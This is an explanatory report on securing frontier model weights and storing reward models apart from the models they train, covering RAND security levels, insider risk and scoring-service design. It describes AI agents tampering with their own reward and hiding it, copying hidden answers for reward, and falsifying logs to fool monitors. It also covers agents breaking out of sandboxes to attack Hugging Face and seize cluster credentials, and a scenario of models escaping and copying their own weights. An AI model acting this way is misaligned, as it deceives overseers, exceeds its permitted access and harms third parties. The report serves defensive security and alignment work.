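# Storing reward models separately and limiting researchers' access to frontier model weights

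## What are model weights and reward models, and who handles them?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine what it does. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. For companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models, weights are among their most valuable files. These files include the weights of reward models, which are neural networks that score another model's answers during training.

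A reward model, like the model it helps train, consists of weights. One recommendation is to store the two sets of weights separately, so that a person or AI system that gains access to one does not automatically gain access to the other. Another is to let researchers use a model without being able to read or copy its weights. Both recommendations affect people who work with these files every day.

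### How training produces the weights

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second International AI Safety Report.

A language model's weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and has it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). Each error moves the weights slightly towards values that would have made the right token more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The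 developer then usually fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with well-written answers.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own answers. At this stage the model is called the policy model, and whatever produces the scores is called the grader. In a typical round, the policy model receives a prompt, such as a request to fix a faulty program, and writes several answers. The grader scores each one. The training software then changes the policy model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the changed weights, and a training run can contain thousands of rounds.

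Without a brake, this loop can drive the model towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers commonly add one in the form of a reference model, the earlier version from which reinforcement learning started, and train the policy model to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The reference model's weights never change, but the training software needs access to them for the whole run.

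Graders come in several kinds. For mathematics or code, a test program may be enough: the answer is right or it isn't, and the program has no weights at all. A language model that follows a written rubric can also do the scoring. Reward models are useful for qualities that no test program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. To build one, a developer typically takes a language model, replaces the final layer (which gives probabilities for the next token) with a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the result on pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual formula turns two scores into a prediction of which answer people will prefer:

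P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model gives each answer a numerical score. When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. When one leads by two points, the predicted probability that a person will choose it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until these predictions fit the human choices as well as possible. After that, its weights usually stay fixed while the policy model's weights change.

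### The copies a developer keeps

Developers publish little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the main gaps in the evidence. The training process itself, though, implies most of the inventory:

- The pretrained base model, which embodies the most expensive part of the work.
- Intermediate checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training, and developers save them at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of progress. Such a file often includes the training algorithm's own working numbers, which can make it several times as large as the weights alone.
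- Final checkpoints, the versions that customers use. Serving many customers at once means loading the same weights onto many machines. Some of these copies are quantised, meaning that they store each weight with fewer digits to save memory.
- Versions without refusal training. Testers need these because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question conceals whether it could have answered.
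- Reward models, with checkpoints of their own.
- Safety classifiers, usually smaller models that screen what goes into the main model and what comes out.

Each extra copy of a model's weights gives attackers another opportunity to steal them. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organisation. The report lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 routes of attack. Protecting the final checkpoint well achieves little if last month's checkpoint is on a poorly guarded server.

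### Who uses them

RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access through an interface, and installation at a customer's site. Different people handle the weights in each setting. Engineers run the training jobs and restart them when they fail. Researchers fine-tune checkpoints or look inside a running model to see how it arrives at an answer. Test teams probe versions that haven't had refusal training, and other engineers try to make the model run faster and more cheaply.

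AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, have joined these users. Bengio and colleagues list research and software engineering among agents' uses. An agent that launches training jobs needs permission to do so, and that permission can bring it close to the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted information to an unauthorized user. They are concerned with research secrets, but an assistant could reveal passwords and keys that protect weights in the same way.

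Three terms sort these users by what they could do:

- Direct access is the ability to read the weights, or to run unrestricted code on a machine that holds them and can send data out freely.
- Indirect access is use of a model through an interface or environment designed so that the user cannot take away a copy of its weights. Someone who types questions into a chatbot has indirect access of the most limited sort.
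- An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access who may misuse it, or whose access an attacker may take over. RAND's own examples are human, such as disgruntled employees, but an agent holding a researcher's credentials poses much the same problem.

According to RAND, most uses of weights do not require "flexible read access" to the whole file, which makes weights easier to protect than a model's design. An engineer can memorise the design, but not the trillion numbers that may make up the weights.

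### What a thief gains

Weights are the product of nearly everything a developer spends on making a model, so someone who steals them has to pay only for running the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND collected training costs for two 2023 models, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for about 16 trillion tokens of output.

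Someone who steals the weights still needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, though the structure of the weights may reveal it. The thief also needs hardware. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of more than a dozen chips with 80 gigabytes each. That rules out a hobbyist with a laptop, but not a state or a criminal group that can rent servers.

Size also affects how hard the weights are to steal. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a gigabit network connection in a little over two hours. RAND treats large size as an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. This advantage exists only if someone monitors the connection or limits what can pass through it.

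Once model weights are exfiltrated, meaning moved out of the developer's systems without authorisation, the developer can no longer see how the model is used. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its model Claude, some of them in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company supervises. On a thief's own machines there are no accounts to ban, and no filters unless the thief installs them. The developer's remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which further training can remove. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, who concludes that almost nothing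 stops abuse once someone has the weights.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them. Nevo accepts this point for economic or strategic competition, but notes that a theft might still be worth years of progress to the attacker. The point matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model appears.

A developer has other secrets besides its weights, and some may at times be more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training method can be worth more in some respects than a stolen weight file, since it improves every model the thief goes on to build, though they grant that the weight file provides "immediate, deployable capability". But a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to exploit a method, so weights are useful to a far wider range of attackers. Weights are also the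 asset a developer has the best chance of securing, which is RAND's other reason for concentrating on them.

A stolen reward model contains many human judgements about good and bad answers in a form that another developer could use for training, although it cannot hold a conversation.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA shows how easily a developer can lose control of model weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it defended its release strategy. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* said this was the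 first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

A similar leak happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar and very capable model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantised copy of an older model and carried a watermark, which may help to trace a leak but cannot undo it.

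Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so these cases are better evidence of the risks of direct access than of the risk of theft by skilled attackers. The public record is a poor guide to such theft. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Attackers and security levels

To compare defences, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both scales unchanged in 2026. The security levels are cumulative, and the last column lists only a few of the measures each one adds.

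| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of a single operation | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage on servers only, monitoring of copies |
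| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Use only through software interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
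| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, while SL5 is defined more weakly, as a level at which one could "plausibly" claim this. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The benchmarks come from interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. A few thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

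The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A calculation by Nevo, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, shows why the number of people with access matters. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak the file, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The chance that somebody does is therefore about 64%. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation treats the employees as independent. With 99.9% confidence in each, the risk drops to about 5%, but few employers could justify that much confidence when the file is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and employees might be bribed or extorted.

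RAND's experts disagreed over what to do about this. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict with the SL3 rule in the table, which lets authorised staff keep using the weights, but through interfaces that make it hard to take a copy.

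## Why keep reward models apart from the models they train?

RAND's rule about interfaces limits what someone can do with one model's weights, while separate storage limits what else that person can access. Training software needs both the policy model and the reward model in every round of reinforcement learning. It is easier to store them together under the same permissions, so anyone who wants to separate them has to explain why.

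### Where the recommendation comes from

No known published source argues in detail for separate storage. The best-known guidance covers related topics. RAND set out to protect the learnable parameters that encode a model's "core capabilities", a description that fits the model being trained better than the reward model that scores it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a long catalogue of risks and countermeasures for people who write AI safety standards. Its cybersecurity entries include role-based access control, "least privilege" (an AI system may do only what its task requires), limits on network bandwidth, and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running programs), but not separate storage of reward models.

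*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes limiting the number of people who can access weights on their own by building interfaces through which normal training work can continue. It also proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider, subject to monitoring and access control, in case the model itself is the threat. An untrusted insider clearly shouldn't have access to its own grader, though this is an inference from the paper's approach.

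Research on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, uses wording closer to the idea of separate storage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested borrowing methods from computer security to "isolate the agent from its reward signal through a sandbox". *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) requires that the "reward oracle and ground truth" (the source of the score and the correct answers) be "cryptographically/physically unreachable from the agent". Both passages concern what a running agent can access, and neither covers where a developer should keep the files or which employees should be able to open them.

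The case for separate storage is therefore a reconstruction from security practice and the record of how training goes wrong. Separate storage has three aims. It should prevent a single theft from yielding both a model and a tool for training it further. It should stop the people who run training from changing the reward on their own authority. And it should keep a model in training from reaching its own grader. The evidence for the third aim is by far the strongest.

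### Limiting what one theft yields

A thief who wants to improve a stolen policy model's mathematics or code can grade its answers with a test program. Improving its clarity or tact requires human comparisons of answers, which the thief would not have to collect if they had also stolen the reward model.

A stolen reward model may also be unusually well suited to a policy model taken from the same storage system. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that during training the policy model gradually drifts towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The scores then become less accurate and easier to exploit. A reward model is therefore most reliable on answers like those it learned from, which often come from earlier versions of the same policy model.

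A reward model can also push training in the opposite direction from the one its makers wanted. This happened by accident at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue pieces of text in ways that people would rate highly. A rewrite of the training code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, the brake that keeps the policy model close to the reference model, and the language stayed natural. In effect the software was maximising

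− average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it finished.

The reward model's scores correctly marked what people disliked, but the code trained the policy model towards the low scores. A network that can recognise bad answers well enough to discourage them contains much of the information needed to encourage them. If someone stole a reward model built for safety training together with the model it was meant to make safe, the reward model could help them train the other to behave harmfully.

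A thief may not need the reward model much, though. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning can undo a model's safety training, but other kinds of further training can too, and Gipiškis and colleagues note that this takes far fewer resources than the original training. A capable stolen model can also grade outputs itself by following a written rubric. Storing the reward model separately mainly inconveniences a thief who wants to keep improving the model in ways that depend on human taste. A rival laboratory is more likely to want this than a criminal who only wants to remove the model's refusals.

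A model might also steal the reward model used to train it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a scenario that researchers at frontier companies are working to prevent, in which a model escapes its sandbox and copies itself to an outside server along with weights, research code and the company's training pipelines. A reward model would be useful to the escaped copy, which could use it to continue its own training if it had enough hardware.

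### Separating the power to change the reward

Someone who alters a reward model can do more damage than someone who copies it. Developers can use one reward model in many training runs, and the alteration affects every policy model trained on its scores. Such reuse is likely to grow. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it was integrating "alignment reward models", which discourage unsafe behaviour, into reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Anyone who could change one of these undetected would influence a whole generation of models.

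The change could be small. The training objective, average score minus the KL penalty, has a known best solution:

probability of an answer ∝ reference model's probability × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that someone alters a reward model so that it adds half a point to any answer recommending a certain product, that all answers otherwise score the same, and that β is 0.1. The odds of such an answer then rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. If the reference model recommended the product in 1% of its answers, the ideal policy model would recommend it in about 60%. Real training never quite reaches the ideal, but it moves in that direction. Meanwhile the alteration would be hard to spot in any single comparison. Half a point changes the reward model's prediction for two otherwise equal answers from 50% to about 62%, which a reviewer could easily take for an ordinary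 quirk of taste.

The 2019 accident is also relevant because one wrong sign redirected an entire training run and nobody noticed until the end. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that letting the people who rate answers stop the run could have prevented the failure, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

However, the fault was in the training code, and the reward model's weights were intact. Storing those weights separately would not have prevented this failure if anyone could still edit the line of code that applies the score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as parts of the reward function, and advises developers to document and version them together with the reward model. The human comparisons also need protection, because someone who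 can change enough of them can change the next reward model without opening its file.

Security specialists call the underlying principle separation of duties. A bank applies it when one employee enters a large payment and another has to approve it. In training, engineers could start and restart runs with a given reward model but not modify it. A smaller group could modify it, but someone else would have to review their changes. Shah and colleagues want something similar for weights in general, because they are concerned about people who can act unilaterally.

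AI agents make this separation more urgent. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. Transformer also warns that a model could subtly sabotage the code researchers use for experiments, and cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. Leaving notes is very different from rewriting a successor's reward, but an agent allowed to both launch training jobs and edit reward code has the access to do the latter, on purpose or by mistake.

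The obvious objection to separate storage is that reward models have to change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered training a fixed reward function in advance, so that the agent could not influence it, but noted that such a function cannot keep learning. As the policy model drifts, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and someone has to update the reward model, perhaps in the middle of an expensive run. Requiring a second signature is most irritating then, but it may also be most useful, since a routine code change caused the 2019 failure.

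The survey recommends testing a policy model's improvement with a measure other than the reward model used to train it. If the same person can alter both the reward model and the test, agreement between the two is little evidence that the policy model has improved.

### Keeping the grader out of the model's reach

Modern training gives the policy model considerable freedom to act. To learn programming, for example, it runs commands and edits files on a simulated computer, which may also hold the tests that will grade it. *The Off-Support Barrier* explains that this is dangerous because a grader that checks only the final result rewards any way of reaching it. If changing the tests is easier than fixing the program, and the grader doesn't detect the change, training strengthens the habit of changing tests, even if the model has no ill will.

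In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied how far such habits could spread. At Anthropic, they trained a language model in a series of environments that were increasingly open to abuse. In an early one, the model could earn a higher score by flattering a user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. Finally, they tested the model in an environment they had not trained it on, where it could see and edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

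In 45 of 32,768 trials the model changed its own reward, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model, trained to be helpful but not trained on the series of environments, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model to behave well in the early environments made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

A rate of about one in 730 is low, and the researchers had designed the environments to make cheating easy. The experiment showed that a model could generalise from flattery to tampering, but not that it would do so in a developer's real training runs. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs after the July 2026 break-in described below. OpenAI found that an agent had been asked to re-create a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to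 the hidden library and compare outputs. The agent used a flaw in this setup to reach the library and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also found that this sort of cheating became more common over the training runs leading up to the break-in.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with AI agents, also describes 25 environments in which agents probed the platform instead of the task. In one of these, a hacking contest, they did so in 23 of 146 sessions. Some tried to shut down or trace the program that was carrying out their commands. The report warns that anything a model can see may give away an answer, including error messages, a project's version history, the network and even what the model remembers from pretraining.

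Most of this cheating involves copying answers rather than tampering. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites an audit of 731 agent runs on programming tasks. In 57% of the reward hacks it identified, the agent copied the official repair from the public web. In another 9%, the agent took the repair from the version history supplied with the task. For one frontier model, 63% of the apparent successes on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding test of software repair, were retrieved answers. Storing the official repairs on a separate machine would not have stopped agents from finding them online.

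### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, the model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The models ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could download from the internet.

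The trouble had begun during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Others began to reply, and the service became a message board, although most of these agents were supposed to be working alone. By 26 May agents were using it to get online, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were online again through a previously unknown flaw.

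OpenAI's models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym. Between 10 and 13 July, they took control of parts of its production systems, using credentials that users had left exposed and flaws in the site's software. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's first statement, the purpose was to obtain "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert the previous day about unusual activity in its own systems.

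Tasks that seemed impossible drove much of the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This pattern fits what a developer might expect if models target the grader mostly when honest work has failed.

The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from ExploitGym's public code. They concluded from the same material that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, so they kept looking for complete solutions. OpenAI's internal grader did not check this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested keeping an agent from understanding how its reward is generated. Here the agents had a partial and mistaken understanding of the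 grader, which prolonged the attack.

The solutions were stored separately by any ordinary standard, since another company, Hugging Face, held them on its own network and behind its own access controls. But the agents could still reach them, because the sandbox had access to the package service and the package service had access to the internet. Separate storage did not help while every link in that chain was open. A reward model in a second storage account at the same developer would be much closer to the model it trains than these solutions were to the agents.

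Separately from the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July and obtained access tokens for the service where the company keeps passwords and keys. If a developer stores its reward models apart from the models they train but keeps the keys to both stores in a service like that one, an agent with such tokens may be able to open both.

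ExploitGym was an evaluation, so its scores did not change any model's weights. In training, a successful break-in would have done more lasting harm, because the reward would have made the model more likely to try the same approach again. The copied software library is better evidence of this risk than ExploitGym is.

Some of the agents tried to alter their message logs or plant code in the grader's environment to hide their cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to falsify the record of their actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. This modestly supports keeping evidence and graders beyond a model's control, although OpenAI did not test what would have happened without that protection.

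Isolation cannot fix a poor grader. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating in agent tests, calls isolation "not sufficient alone" because some faults lie in how a grader interprets results, and restricting access to the grader does not remove them. One example is a grader that awards a pass when its own check malfunctions. A policy model can also get a high score from a reward model by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The developer cannot block this route because the reward model has to read the answer to score it.

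Other defences might have stopped the July agents sooner. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also concluded that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Neither measure requires separate storage, but they depend on the model following its instructions or revealing its plans, and a closed connection does not.

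OpenAI restricted storage of the research model afterwards. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of that model's family. It isolated the checkpoints and removed the available copies from their original research locations. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had identified only after the initial lockdown.

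## How would separate storage work in training, and how much would it protect?

After the July break-in, OpenAI locked away a checkpoint that nobody was using. A developer cannot do this with a reward model during a training run, because the training software needs the model's scores in every round. To keep the reward model separate, the developer therefore has to run it as a service, a program on separate machines that receives answers and sends back scores.

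### A training step with a separate scoring service

Engineers already build training systems this way, mostly to save time and money. In *DistRS*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) call the arrangement "reward-as-a-service" and report that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses it. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the machines that write answers can have them scored by a remote server running the reward model. The open-source training framework verl supports this too, and its *Reward Loop* documentation page includes an example of a reward function that sends a request to a remote service.

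The aim in these systems is efficiency. With security controls added, one round of training might go as follows:

1. The generating machines, which hold a copy of the policy model's weights, take a batch of prompts and write several answers to each.
2. They send the prompts and answers to the scoring service, with a credential that allows them to request scores and nothing else.
3. The scoring service runs each answer through the reward model. It returns one number per answer, the version of the reward model that produced it, and a digital signature, which lets the recipient check that nobody has changed the message on the way.
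4. The training machines check the signature and the version, work out the KL penalty from the policy model and the reference model, and adjust the policy model's weights.
5. They copy the new weights to the generating machines, and the next round begins.

| Machines | Weights they hold | What they send out | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating machines | Policy model | Prompts and answers | Training engineers |
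| Scoring service | Reward model | One signed score per answer | A separate reward group |
| Training machines | Policy model and reference model | New policy weights, to the generating machines only | Training engineers |

The reward model's file stays encrypted in its own store. Only the scoring machines can get its key, which is kept in a different password service from the keys to the policy model's checkpoints.

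When someone in the reward group changes the reward model, a second member approves the new file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters any weight. The service loads only files with approved fingerprints.

In practice, controls can be looser. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model with a system that puts new reward models into service automatically once they pass validation tests. Such tests should catch a broken reward model, but they would probably miss one that adds half a point to answers recommending a certain product, unless somebody had thought to test for that.

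Reward models are easier to separate than most parts of a training system because their weights usually stay fixed during a run. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, uses this to run scoring as a service that keeps no data from one request to the next. Any copy of the reward model can therefore score any answer, and no unsaved work is lost if a machine crashes.

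The main drawback of separate storage is idle hardware. Gao and colleagues set aside four chips for a reward model with 7 billion weights and found that it used only 7.4% of the chips' capacity on average, because answers arrive in bursts. This is a good reason to put everything on the same machines, and Zhu and colleagues say developers often run learned reward models on chips that have just finished generating answers.

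Gao and colleagues avoided the waste by moving the reward model to a pool of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. In a test with three training jobs, use of the reward model's chips rose from 6% to 88%, and the time to generate and score a batch of answers fell from 158 seconds to 77. Much of the speed-up presumably came from giving the freed chips to generation, and the pool's chips were in addition to the 16 in the test cluster. For security, such a pool should run nothing but reward models. If it also ran other teams' programs, the reward model would still share machines with other software.

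Remote scoring adds little delay. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 0.01 seconds per call and a maximum of 2.1 seconds, while a whole training step in one of their profiles took about six minutes. Dependence on a single service is a bigger concern. Training cannot continue until every answer in the batch has its score, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so an outage stops the run. An engineer under pressure might then replace missing scores with a default value that looks harmless, and a policy model could learn to trigger the default.

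### How much data has to move

Suppose that the policy model writes 1,024 answers in a round, each 2,000 tokens long, and that the software stores each token as a 4-byte number. The answers take up

1,024 × 2,000 × 4 = 8,192,000 bytes

or about 8 megabytes, which a gigabit connection carries in less than a tenth of a second. The scores come back as one 4-byte number each, 4,096 bytes in all, or about 4 kilobytes.

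For a model that fills a terabyte, the updated policy weights come to roughly 120,000 times as much data as the answers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the training and generating machines form physically separate pools, and the training machines send the new weights to every copy of the model in the generating pool. Apple's system saves the weights to a shared server, and the generating machines load them from there. That server is one more place where a thief could find a complete copy. On very fast internal networks, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, cut the transfer time to 1.3 seconds for models with a trillion weights.

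This difference in volume makes a reward model well suited to separate storage, because the scoring service needs to send out very little data. A reward model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes. If the service can send out no more than 4 kilobytes per round, then 10,000 rounds release about 41 megabytes. A thief who replaced every score with a piece of the weights would still get only 0.3% of the file. The connection between the training machines and the generating machines can't have a limit like that, and monitoring it for suspiciously large transfers wouldn't help, because every round includes one.

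The gap is sometimes narrower. When the policy model is an agent, an "answer" can include the whole record of its work, and Gao and colleagues saw scoring requests of up to 5.2 megabytes. A batch of 1,024 requests of that size would come to about 5.3 gigabytes. Weight updates can also be much smaller. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that about 99% of the weights look the same after an update, because most changes are too small to survive rounding to the number format the generating machines use. They sent only the weights that had changed, in compressed form, and so cut the data by a factor of about 60 to 100, which would reduce a terabyte to 10 to 17 gigabytes.

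Neither finding affects the 4 kilobytes of scores, so the scoring service can keep its tight limit on outgoing data. Smaller updates to the policy model let the developer put a tighter limit on that model's connection, but they also mean that someone who already has one full copy needs far less data to keep it up to date.

Limiting how much data can leave the reward model's storage protects its weights, but someone could still use its scores to copy its behavior. Ten thousand training rounds produce about 10 million scored answers. A developer that logs them all has in effect assembled a training set for imitating its reward model, so it should guard the logs as closely as the weights.

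### Where there is little or nothing to separate

Some training methods have no reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the developer trains the policy model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of the other. A developer using DPO therefore has no reward model to store separately, but still has to protect the comparisons and the training code from unauthorised changes.

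When a model judges its own answers, the grader and the policy model are the same weights. In *LaSeR* (2025), for example, the policy model learns to score its own answers during reinforcement learning. A developer could freeze an earlier copy of the model and run it elsewhere as the judge, so that the judge doesn't change along with the policy model. This would do little to keep the judge secret, since anyone who stole the policy model would have something very close to the judge.

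Test programs have no weights to steal, but the tests and the correct answers are worth protecting. Zhu and colleagues describe a grader for programming-contest problems that compiles the policy model's program, fetches test cases from remote storage, runs the program and checks its output. Separate storage suits this grader well because the test cases never have to be on the machine where the policy model works. But running the program creates a risk that a reward model doesn't, since a reward model only reads what the policy model wrote. The program therefore needs to run in a sandbox inside the scoring service, without access to the expected outputs. This requires many sandboxes, as Zhu and colleagues mention workloads that occupy hundreds of thousands of processors at once.

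Developers also use reward models outside training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that systems for answering users often rely on reward models to judge responses. Such a system might generate several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one. The reward model then has to keep up with customer traffic, which means more copies on more machines, close to the main model.

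In the Laguna report, the system that runs finished models also generates answers for reinforcement learning and serves automated evaluations, internal users and customers. Sharing software this way makes it tempting to keep everything in one place, but a developer could keep the reward model it trains with in a separate service and use a smaller or older one in its products. A break-in on the customer side would then not reach the reward model used to train the next generation of models.

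### How much of the reward can a thief read from the policy model?

Even if separate storage prevents anyone from copying the reward model, someone who steals the policy model may still be able to work out much of what the reward model preferred, because training transfers those preferences into the policy model's weights.

The standard training objective shows how. For a single prompt, the software tries to maximise

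Σ policy(y) × [reward(y) − β × log(policy(y) / reference(y))]

where y is a possible answer, policy(y) and reference(y) are the probabilities that the two models give it, and Σ means adding up over all possible answers. Now take the best solution given earlier, written as an equation and called the target:

target(y) = reference(y) × e^(reward(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. Solving this equation for the reward gives

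reward(y) = β × log(target(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z

and putting that into the objective turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target)

Training cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy model's probabilities equal the target's. At that point, as Rafailov and colleagues showed,

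reward(y) = β × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

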